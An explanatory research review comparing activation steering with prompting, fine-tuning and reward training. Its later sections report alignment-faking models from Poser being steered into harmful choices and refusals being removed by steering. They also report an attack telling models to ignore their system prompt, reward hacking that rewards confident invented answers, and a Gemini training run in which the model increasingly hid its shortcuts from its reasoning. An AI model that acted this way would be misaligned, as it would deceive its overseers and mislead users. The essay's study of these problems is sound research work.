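The evidence of generalisation did not hold up either. The old model's vector had raised one score from 25% to 56% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot a made-up answer, but a labelling error had swapped the right and wrong answers. With the labels corrected, the vectors at best left performance unchanged. When the models wrote free-form answers, a judge had preferred the old steered model 56.6% of the time, but steering made the new model's answers slightly worse. Turner and Kurzeja confirmed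 this by rating pairs of answers without knowing which was which. A Google team that had strongly preferred steering for its own product now strongly preferred a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before the conversation.

Turner called the result "largely negative" and wrote that Greenblatt's scepticism had predicted it better than his own view had. That is fair to say of the claim that steering would stack with other methods, but it is less clear that steering did worse than they did. On a test of this size, the gap between 92.6% and 95% is six or seven questions. On the old model, the extra 1.5 points from combining the vector with LoRA was also smaller than the standard error of 1.7. Turner and Kurzeja came to think that TruthfulQA was a poor dataset, in which a method could score well by learning simple patterns in the answers. This doubt applies to the prompts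 and the LoRA as much as to the vector.

The trial did not include reinforcement learning, so it tested Greenblatt's expectations about steering but not his claim about RLHF. It also shows that a steering result can become outdated when the underlying model gets better at using its prompt, because that raises the baseline.

### AxBench

A single dataset about truthfulness is a narrow basis for ranking methods. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test, in which a method has to make a model work a given concept into its answers while still doing what the user asked. It uses 500 concepts, ranging from the Golden Gate Bridge to features of computer code, for each of four settings (two layers in each of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B).

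The methods get 144 training examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote half of them by answering ordinary instructions in a way that brought in the concept. The other half are the Gemma model's answers to other instructions, without the concept. To test a method, the researchers give the steered model ten new instructions per concept and allow up to 128 tokens per answer. They try 14 steering strengths, pick the one that scores best on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five.

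GPT-4o-mini also acts as the judge. It gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it addresses the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three marks is zero, the overall score is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the bridge scores zero, as does one that repeats "bridge" until it stops making sense. An ordinary average would give either answer 1.33 if its other two marks were perfect. This rule matters for steering because stronger vectors made the models worse at following instructions with every method tested.

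The average scores came out as follows:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 0.714 | not run | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
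| Supervised steering vector | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

Difference in means is essentially CAA applied to whole answers. ReFT-r1 is a vector that Wu, Arora and colleagues trained jointly to detect a concept and to produce it. They ranked prompting first, fine-tuning second, and steering "still far behind".

That summary depends on how one separates fine-tuning from activation steering. LoReFT counts as fine-tuning in the ranking, but it leaves the model's weights alone and edits activations, by an amount that depends on the current activation. Only full fine-tuning and LoRA change the weights, and the researchers had the resources to run full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts for the smaller model. ReFT-r1 was not far behind LoRA overall and beat it in one of the two 9B settings. The results count much more against simple vectors like CAA than against intervening on activations in general.

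AxBench also provides little direct evidence about RLHF. All the fine-tuning was supervised imitation of the example answers, with no preference training or reward. Tasks such as mentioning apple trees on request are very different from being honest or showing good judgement about dangerous requests. An automatic process produced the concept labels, and Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that it favours particular words and misses more abstract ideas.

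Still, the result is indirectly linked to reward training, because prompting won with models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. Its lead was much larger on the larger model. Similarly, better instruction-following had eliminated steering's lead with Gemini. To that extent, steering's main competitor is a product of the kind of training that steering would replace. Steering may depend on this training too. Christopher Ackerman, who has worked on steering, pointed out on LessWrong that if useful directions exist in a model only after RLHF, or after the same procedure with AI feedback, this bears on whether vectors could ever be more than a supplement.

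### Vectors trained on preferences

Some of the gap came from poor training recipes. A few months after AxBench, an overlapping team returned to the benchmark in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and introduced a new loss, reference-free preference steering (RePS). It addresses a problem with the loss of Cao and colleagues, which scores a steered response by how much more likely it is under the steered model than under the unsteered one. That loss tends to keep the steered model close to the original. This is the wrong aim when steering calls for responses that the original model is very unlikely to give, such as an answer to a programming question that brings in the Golden Gate Bridge.

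RePS compares the two responses under the steered model alone. With y^c for the response that contains the concept, y for the ordinary response, and |y| for the number of tokens in y, the quantity it tries to increase is

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y^c|}\log p_v(y^c\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y\mid x), \qquad \beta^{+} = \max\big(\log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y^c\mid x),\,1\big)$$

Here p_v is the steered model's probability and p is the original model's. Dividing by length stops long responses from dominating. The weight β⁺ grows when the original model assigns the concept response a low probability, so the cases that are hardest to steer count most. A second term trains the same vector for suppression by removing the part of each activation that points along v and then rewarding the ordinary response over the concept response.

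Wu, Yu and colleagues used 72 preference pairs for each concept and also trained LoRA on them with the same loss. They added two larger models, on which they tested 100 concepts:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, loss of Cao and colleagues | 0.173 | 0.217 | not run | not run |
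| Vector, imitation | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

The third row is the most surprising, because a vector trained to imitate the example answers had scored close to zero in the original AxBench. Here, a vector trained with the same kind of loss reached 0.568 and 0.788. The new experiments varied the steering strength at random during training and searched many more settings. These changes seem to have mattered more than the switch to preferences, since RePS scored only 0.04 higher than imitation on the largest model.

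The vector scored lower than LoRA on the smallest model and higher on the other three in the table. Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that a longer search might have found better settings for LoRA. Still, the result counts against the idea that changing weights is always the stronger option when both methods learn from the same pairs. Prompting scored 0.28 higher than the vector on the largest model. Scores for the two Gemma-3 models are not directly comparable with those for Gemma-2, because the newer models could write answers up to six times as long and were tested on fewer concepts.

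Work from 2026 has changed parts of the original ranking. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained shift of the activations scored close to a rank-8 LoRA across all 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defends sparse autoencoders, which did badly in 2025, and its full title includes the claim that they "can outperform simple baselines".

These newer results make it hard to rank fine-tuning above steering on AxBench as a general rule, but they do not settle which method a developer should rely on. *Steering LLMs?* uses the steering strength that scores best for each concept, while a prompt has no comparable setting to adjust. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks, including AxBench, for never checking whether a method keeps working at one fixed setting, which matters because somebody running a public service cannot retune the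 vector for every request.

### When a model will not follow its prompt

Prompting does well on these tests partly because the models follow the prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether users could override a developer's instructions by telling the model to ignore its system prompt. They enforced 20 simple rules about what an answer must not contain, using either a system prompt or a vector that suppressed the unwanted feature. Under this attack, the prompt scored 0.275 out of 2 on Gemma-3-27B and the RePS vector scored 0.734. The prompt's score fell to 0.135 when it was placed after the user's message. Without an attack, prompting was better at suppressing the ordinary AxBench concepts, scoring 1.258 to the vector's 1.031.

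The larger models were more vulnerable to this attack when they relied on a prompt, because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. A user cannot turn off a steering vector by writing new instructions, since it acts on the activations whatever the text says.

Jacob Dunefsky, a researcher at Yale, made a broader version of this point in response to the Gemini trial. He accepted that steering might not do much to raise ordinary benchmark scores, but he thought the most important situations for safety are those where telling a model to behave is not enough, because the model is deceptive or has aims of its own. His example was an incident in which Gemini, with no apparent provocation, told a user to kill themselves, although Google had presumably already instructed it to behave well. In such cases a developer may also have no examples of bad behaviour to learn from,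 since nobody knows in advance which inputs will produce it.

Dunefsky and Arman Cohan therefore trained each vector on a single example. One of their tests used a model from Poser, a set of models that other researchers had trained either to behave well or to fake good behavior. The fakers choose a harmful action when the prompt implies that nobody is watching, and a benign one otherwise. They trained each vector on one prompt where the faker behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of the prompts where it normally behaved well. Subtracting it made the model behave well on 83.4% of the prompts where it normally did harm, and changed only 1.1% of its good choices.

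That is an impressive amount of control from one example, and it fits the emergency Greenblatt described, in which a company has caught its model misbehaving and has very little data. But these figures are for the best vector on one model, and the results varied with the training example. They varied more in a second test, where the team trained 24 vectors to stop Gemma-2-2B from refusing harmful requests. The best vector got harmful answers to 96.9% of the requests, but only three of the 24 exceeded 70%. Steering also broke a safeguard that training had put in place, which is evidence of its power but not of its value as a defence.

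Choosing a good vector is harder if the model really is untrustworthy. The researchers could see that subtracting their vector worked because they had the prompts on which the Poser model did harm. A developer could train on such prompts, but without them would have trouble telling a good vector from a useless one. Dunefsky found that trying a vector on a few validation prompts gave some idea of how well it would work, but those prompts have to bring out the behaviour in question.

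His argument is strongest against prompting, which relies on the model following instructions. It is weaker against fine-tuning, which also changes a model without relying on its compliance, and which matched or beat steering in the Gemini trial. The Poser experiment did not include a LoRA trained on the same single example, so it does not show whether the advantage is specific to steering or shared by any method that changes the model's weights or activations.

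## The view that both methods make the same kind of change

Some researchers think that much of what feedback training does is shift a model's activations along a few directions, as a steering vector does. This view nearly contradicts Turner's argument that steering and training are different operations. If these researchers are right, a trained model and a steered one can end up in almost the same state, and the methods differ mainly in how a developer finds the shift.

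The argument for this view starts with the algebra of the last step of the model's computation. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning runs in which the optimiser could change only steering vectors.

### The gap between two tokens

Suppose a model has read a prompt x and might continue with either of two tokens: y₊, which people prefer, or y₋, which they don't. Let h be the final activation, after the last normalisation step. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token's output embedding, written e_y. The logit of y is the dot product of h and e_y, so the softmax gives

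$$\log\pi(y\mid x) = h\cdot e_y - \log\sum_{y'}\exp(h\cdot e_{y'})$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so it is the same for both tokens. Subtracting one log-probability from the other removes it:

$$\log\pi(y_+\mid x) - \log\pi(y_-\mid x) = h\cdot(e_{y_+} - e_{y_-}) = h\cdot v$$

The gap is linear in h, and its gradient with respect to h is v, the difference between the two output embeddings, which does not depend on the prompt. In a toy model whose activations have two numbers, suppose h = (1, 2), e₊ = (1, 0) and e₋ = (0, 1). Then v = (1, −1) and the gap is −1, so the preferred token is 0.37 times as likely as the other. Adding v to h gives (2, 1) and a gap of +1, which makes the preferred token 2.7 times as likely.

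A steering vector u at this point in the model has the same kind of effect. Adding αu changes the gap by αu·v on every prompt, though it also moves the logits of all the other tokens.

The identity also describes DPO when each response is a single token. Writing c for the reference model's gap, the DPO loss becomes −log σ(β(h·v − c)), and its gradient is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(h\cdot v - c)\big)\,v$$

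The factor in front of v is a single number, so on any prompt where people compare these two tokens, DPO moves h along v, and the prompt affects only how far. At the start of training, h·v equals c and the factor is β/2. The factor shrinks as the model's gap grows past the reference model's.

This does not yet show that DPO adds a vector. The optimiser changes h only indirectly, by changing the weights, and the effect may differ from prompt to prompt. Researchers have to measure whether these changes in h point in the same direction.

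### From one pair to one direction

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) made these measurements and concluded that DPO amounts to steering. In their argument, each preference pair has its own v, and the combined effect of all the pairs lies in the space that those vectors span. The researchers expect a common direction if the vectors cluster around a few attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because that space then has few dimensions.

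To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two public datasets of preferences about assistants' answers, keeping the token embeddings fixed. For each example, they subtracted the original model's final-layer activation from the trained model's, then compared this shift with the average shift across examples. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96.

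They also put all the shifts in a matrix and computed its singular values, whose squares measure how much of the total change lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, so the second direction carried less than 1% as much of the change as the first. One direction dominated in the same way in roughly the top third of the layers.

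Raina and colleagues then subtracted the average shift from the DPO model's activations, which almost restored the original model's behaviour. Moving the original model's activations along a preference vector raised an automatic judge's alignment scores and reduced toxicity up to a moderate strength, but stronger shifts made the answers drift away from what the user had asked. People who use steering vectors face the same trade-off.

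These results are good evidence that DPO produced a fairly uniform shift in the final layer of this model. The link to the algebra is weaker, because Raina and colleagues treat the average shift and the embedding difference v as one vector. The average shift is measured over a whole dataset, while v is defined for one pair of tokens, and the identity does not imply that the two coincide. The shifts also vary somewhat in direction. With a cosine between 0.92 and 0.96, 8% to 15% of a shift's squared length lies outside the average direction, and this small remainder could still determine how the model handles unusual prompts.

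They also draw the broader conclusion that DPO teaches a model how to behave and not "what to believe". The measurements are not enough to show this, because a uniform shift in the last layer is compatible with many different changes in earlier layers, and nobody has established what a change of belief would look like in activations.

Other work supports the more modest claim. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had already described DPO training against toxicity as learning an offset to the residual stream that moves activations out of the regions that lead to toxic text. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) used activation patching to copy middle-layer activations from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 into the corresponding base model while it ran. This made the base model behave in the aligned way more often, and copying only the leading few directions of the activations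 could produce the full effect.

*Alignment is Localized* covered one family of models and part of one dataset. It found the change in the middle layers, whereas Raina and colleagues found it near the final layer. Both findings can be right, since a shift that enters the residual stream in the middle layers carries on to the later ones. But they do not support the view that preference training adjusts only the model's last few layers.

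### What a fixed vector can and cannot express

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) accept the identity but explain that little follows from it alone. If the preferred token is "Sorry" in one example and "Paris" in another, each example shifts h in its own direction, and the identity does not imply a common one. Treating the direction as nearly constant is an additional approximation, which they attribute to Raina and colleagues.

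They also point out that the identity covers whole responses only in part. Let k be the position at which the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l first differ. Then

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} = h_k\cdot v_k + \sum_{t>k}\log\pi(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t>k}\log\pi(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

Before position k, the two responses are identical and their terms cancel. The simple formula holds exactly at k. After k, the preceding texts differ, so the activations and vocabulary sums also differ and no longer cancel. For two 200-token answers that differ from the first token onward, the formula describes only the first of the 200 positions.

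Their other objection, which matters more for alignment, is that a fixed vector cannot produce every behaviour that depends on context. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a vector at the final layer. Without the vector, the logit of "Sorry" as the first word of the answer minus the logit of "Sure" is −1 on a dangerous request and −5 on a harmless one, so the model tends to comply with both. A vector that raises this gap by 3 gives +2 and −2. If these were the only two words available, the probability of "Sorry" would now be 88% on the dangerous request and 12% on the harmless one. The vector works because the model's logits already distinguished the two requests. But on a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one, the gap might start at −1.5, and the same vector would bring the probability of a refusal to 82%. Changing the vector's strength shifts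 all three gaps by the same amount, so it cannot change their order.

A steering vector's effect can vary more between prompts when it is added at a lower layer. The layers above it are nonlinear, so the same vector can have a large effect on one prompt and hardly any on another. But any such difference has to come from computations that the original model already performs, whereas changing the weights can alter those computations.

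Jafari and colleagues designed their method to avoid this limitation. They used the DPO loss to train low-rank additions to the weight matrices in attention, so the resulting shift in activations varies with the text. They then compared the average shift with a CAA vector for the same concept, across 150 concepts and six models. The two agreed more closely for broad changes, such as switching to another language or output format, than for tasks such as developing a discourse or framing an argument, which require different changes at different points in the text.

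The comparison gives a rough idea of which behaviours a single direction can capture, but it can't show that no such direction exists for a given behaviour. As Jafari and colleagues note, a low score means only that the trained shift matches the CAA vector poorly, and some other fixed vector might match it better. A more direct test would be to optimise the fixed vectors themselves and measure how much of the benefit of training they reproduce.

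### Reinforcement learning with only vectors to train

Sinii and colleagues ran that test on mathematics in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They used the same reward to train one vector per layer, a rank-4 LoRA, and all of the model's weights, then compared the results. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so the vectors contain about 131,000 numbers in total, compared with the model's eight billion weights.

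They used two sets of problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, which draws on competition questions. Each test had 500 problems, and the score is the percentage of correct solutions, averaged over eight attempts at each problem. These are the results when training and testing used the same set:

| Model | Problems | Untrained | All weights | Vectors only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.63 | 78.91 | 73.84 | 76.49 |
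| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.26 | 86.49 | 79.89 | 85.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.08 | 76.49 | 70.36 | 74.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.03 | 87.22 | 87.22 | 85.41 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.51 | 44.48 | 51.39 | 53.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.73 | 70.44 | 65.27 | 69.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.76 | 27.39 | 22.05 | 24.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.51 | 52.39 | 50.81 | 50.40 |

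On GSM8K, the vectors produced between 88% and 100% of the gain from training all the weights. That is far more than one would expect from the vectors in most steering experiments. The main difference is that these vectors were trained with a reward.

The starting scores of around 1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B probably understate their ability at school mathematics. A solution counted only if it put the correct answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and a model without instruction training may fail to do this. Some of the large gain could therefore come from learning how to present an answer. The instruction-tuned Llama is a clearer case, since it started at 66.03. It reached 87.22 whether the optimiser could change eight billion parameters or 131,000.

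The vectors fell short of full training most clearly in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the base Llama, where they scored five to seven points lower on both sets. Sinii and colleagues also tested each trained model on the set it had not been trained on, for 16 comparisons in all. The vectors scored lower than full training in ten, the same in one and higher in five.

LoRA usually narrowed the remaining gap, although they write that it always bridged it. On GSM8K, LoRA cut the shortfall of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 5.07 points to 2.42, that of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 6.60 to 1.08, and that of the base Llama from 6.13 to 2.25. Of the ten comparisons in which the vectors fell short, LoRA reached the score of full training in only two, both with Llama models trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K. It plausibly helped because, as they suggest, its correction can vary with the input.

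The cases where the vectors outscored full training are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 6.91 points higher on MATH with vectors than with full training. Sinii and colleagues suggest that updating so few numbers keeps the optimiser from overfitting. But they acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full training may instead have fallen short of its best. If so, the middle column of the table understates what full training can achieve, and the vectors may not match it.

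They take the results as support for the idea that reinforcement learning brings out reasoning the model already had rather than creating new abilities. This depends on their stated working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features already present in the network. The experiment doesn't test that assumption. Amplifying several existing features at once might produce a combination that the original model never used, and it is unclear whether that would count as a new ability.

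### What the trained vectors do

Vectors trained this way are small enough to study, and Sinii and colleagues began by comparing each one with the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary. By the logit-gap identity, a vector that points along a token's output embedding would favour that token if it went straight to the unembedding matrix. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the vector at layer 30, near the top of the model, pointed towards connecting words such as "because" and "therefore". At layer 17, the closest tokens related to correctness and checking. At layer 2, they were mostly programming terms and people's names. The results from lower layers are less reliable because many more layers transform the vector before it reaches the output.

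Sinii and colleagues' follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, looked for the mechanism in two larger runs, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen scored 42.9 with one vector at every layer and 43.8 with full training, while Llama scored 25.8 and 26.4. Before training, Qwen had scored 14.3 and Llama 11.7.

Those figures come from sampling each token at random from the model's distribution, which greatly lowers an untrained model's score. When Qwen always took its most likely token, the untrained model scored 24.8, the vectors 42.6 and full training 46.0, so the vectors produced about 84% of the gain from full training instead of 97%. This means that training and steering both helped partly by making the model less erratic when it samples, and the vectors did less well on the rest of the gain.

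They then trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen, the best single layer reached an accuracy of 40.1. The last-layer vector reached only 29.4, but it still produced half the improvement of full training. It worked by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When the researchers removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. In Llama the word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

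The Llama result also shows the limits of a fixed vector. When the model always took its most likely token, appending "Step" worked better than the vector that led the researchers to it. This is probably because the word appears once, at the start, while the vector keeps pushing in the same direction at every later token, where the push no longer helps.

The vector one layer further down had more effects. It worked mainly through the last layer's MLP and largely bypassed attention. Besides the opening word, it made words that continue the working more likely, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", which may stop the model from finishing too early. It also made line breaks and code comment markers more likely.

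The vectors at lower layers are still poorly understood, but the follow-up rules out the simple account that they all act along one direction for good reasoning. In Qwen, the shift caused by a vector added early was almost the same for every token one layer later. It then varied more between tokens as it passed through more layers, and it soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors that training finds at those layers. If there were one direction for good reasoning, the shift should have resembled those vectors. A constant added at one layer thus turns into a change that partly depends on the text. This makes the idea of a shared "kind of change" more complicated than Raina and colleagues' picture of one direction, since many different constants can raise the same score in different ways.

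The vectors also transferred to related models, with mixed results. Vectors trained on the base Llama gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, while transfer in the other direction gave 28%. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen family, vectors from the mathematics model made the instruction-tuned model worse.

### How small the change is and how to find it

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tested the idea outside language in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. They studied six image generators and two video generators that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning, for example to write legible text in pictures. They froze the original generators and fitted fixed vectors to reproduce the trained ones' outputs. The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement in reward for the image models, and 89.8%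 and 111.9% for the video models. When the researchers instead trained vectors directly on the reward for two of the image tasks, the gains slightly exceeded those from ordinary reinforcement learning. A fixed vector could help with different prompts because the frozen network combined it with information from each prompt. Vectors were less able to match supervised fine-tuning that taught a generator to draw someone it had never seen. For six invented people, they recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size did better. This fits the idea that a fixed vector is better at using a model's existing abilities than at adding new content.

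Together with the mathematics runs, this is strong evidence that the useful part of some reinforcement learning is small. One constant per layer can replace most of a change to billions of weights, because the frozen network adapts it to each prompt. The evidence that full training makes the same change inside a language model is weaker, because two models can get the same score by different means, and we cannot tell from the scores in the mathematics experiments whether they did.

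The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. The language experiments used models of up to eight billion parameters and a program that checked the final answer. None trained vectors against a reward model learned from human judgements, as RLHF would. Starting a solution with "To" is a good habit on nearly every mathematics problem, so applying it everywhere does little harm. But much of what people want from an aligned assistant, such as knowing when to refuse or how frank to be, depends on who is asking and why.

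These results do not mean that a developer could skip the reward, because both sets of vectors depended on one. The vectors for mathematics came from full reinforcement learning runs, which trained fewer parameters but still required a reward and the sampling and marking of solutions. Meral and colleagues fitted their vectors to models that had already been trained with a reward.

The difficulty is finding the right vector, and averaging is an unreliable way to do it. Cao and colleagues had argued that vectors averaged from activations often misrepresent the behaviour they are meant to capture. The image models were an unusually favourable test of averaging, because the researchers had the trained model and could measure exactly how its activations differed from the original's. A developer who has only examples of good and bad answers has less information for choosing a vector. Even so, the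 average difference recovered only 12% to 79% of the gain. For writing legible text it recovered 21.5%, and nearly all of the benefit of the fitted vectors lay in directions perpendicular to the average.

Some of the gain, however, does not require a reward. La Cava and Tagarelli's training-free vectors also raised scores on GSM8K. Adding "To" to the end of a prompt also helps, although researchers discovered this by training a vector on a reward and then working out what it did.

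## What each method optimises against and what it lacks

Reinforcement learning can find useful vectors that averaging misses, because it tries many answers and makes the high-scoring ones more common. It also reinforces answers that score well by mistake. Averaging examples avoids this problem because it doesn't score any of the steered model's answers, but for the same reason, nothing corrects the vector if it points the wrong way.

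### How training reinforces an evaluator's mistakes

Each round of reinforcement learning samples from the model that the previous round updated. Apart from the KL penalty, the loop's only guidance is the scores from an evaluator, such as a reward model or a program that checks results.

Suppose a model lacks the information to answer a question. Half of its answers admit this, and the reward model scores them 0.4. The other half are confident inventions, which score 0.8 because the labellers liked confident answers and could not check the facts. The average score is 0.6, so the policy gradient makes inventions more likely and admissions less likely. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the RLHF objective weights each answer's original probability by the exponential of its score divided by β. Inventions end up about 55 times as likely as admissions (e⁴), or 98% of the total.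 Training thus turns an existing error in the reward model into the language model's normal behaviour.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Examples in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* include wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because they happen to produce high scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that optimisation forces the policy into the evaluator's "null space", meaning changes in behaviour that do not affect the score. This slightly understates the problem in the example above, where the worse answer gets a higher score.

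The harm from reward hacking can spread beyond the task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic finding that models which discovered reward hacks in coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways.

### Overoptimisation

Tracing this process in detail would take more human judgements than most researchers can pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

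The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is not the KL coefficient. If α were 1 and β were 0.4, the gain would peak at 1.79 when the policy had moved about 20 nats. The gain would fall back to zero at about 148 nats, where the policy would be no better than before training.

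Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, one point above average on the true score. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but choosing a higher proxy score still helps. The gold score can fall only if the error behaves differently, for instance if the proxy consistently overrates certain kinds of answer.

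Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

DPO has the same problem. It trains no reward model, but it can overoptimise against its fixed set of labels in much the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality and found that the same formula fitted DPO and similar methods. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that quality can start to decline before DPO has finished one pass through its data.

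Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how much preference data a given amount of optimisation needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one by treating training as a selection problem. They imagine that the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, which limits how good the best known answer can be. The KL budget K limits how strongly the policy can favour it. Together these limits give

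$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Extra data helps very slowly. With p = 1 and a generous KL budget, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 24%. The formula also implies that a developer should let the policy move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the data grows.

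Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by having a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs, then training proxies on them. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score grew with √log M, which explained 99.2% of the variation. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant, but the square root fit better for the two larger proxies. The researchers picked or reweighted answers the original model had already written and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs testing on full reinforcement learning and on human judgements.

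More labels help little if they miss the answers that the evaluator overrates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which a model rarely produces bad outputs but an automated judge prefers them. Say one output in 1,000 is bad and the judge scores it one point too high. With β = 0.1 in the RLHF objective, training multiplies the odds of a bad output by about 22,000, and 96% of outputs become bad. If experts check 100 randomly sampled outputs before training, there is a 90% chance that they see no bad ones. A training run that samples 2,048 answers per step, as in the mathematics experiments of Sinii and colleagues, would produce about two bad outputs in its first step.

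Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, a way to choose which outputs experts label. It draws them from the model that would result from optimising against the flawed judge, with extra weight on that model's rarer outputs. The developer uses the expert labels to correct the judge, and only then trains the final model. In experiments on drafting clinical notes and on sycophancy, this reduced reward hacking, while labelling the original model's outputs did not. The theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which the researchers concede a developer usually cannot verify.

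Developers seem to be making progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But training can also make cheating harder to see, so how reassuring this is depends on whether the tests catch it.

### The Gemini 4 Argon training accident

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, a figure that on its own would have made the penalty look like a success.

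The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The model's reasoning used terms related to hacking 61% less often, while features of its solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26% more common over the same period. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

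If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, the penalty affected what the model said much more than how much it cheated.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. When two solutions use the same shortcut and the model mentions it in only one of them, the penalty gives the other a higher reward. Training then makes the model less likely to mention the shortcut, and more likely to use it if it still earns reward. Google also examined a comparable run in which the reward calculation no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. That is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacks less, although it comes from a small run that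 was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa cited the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

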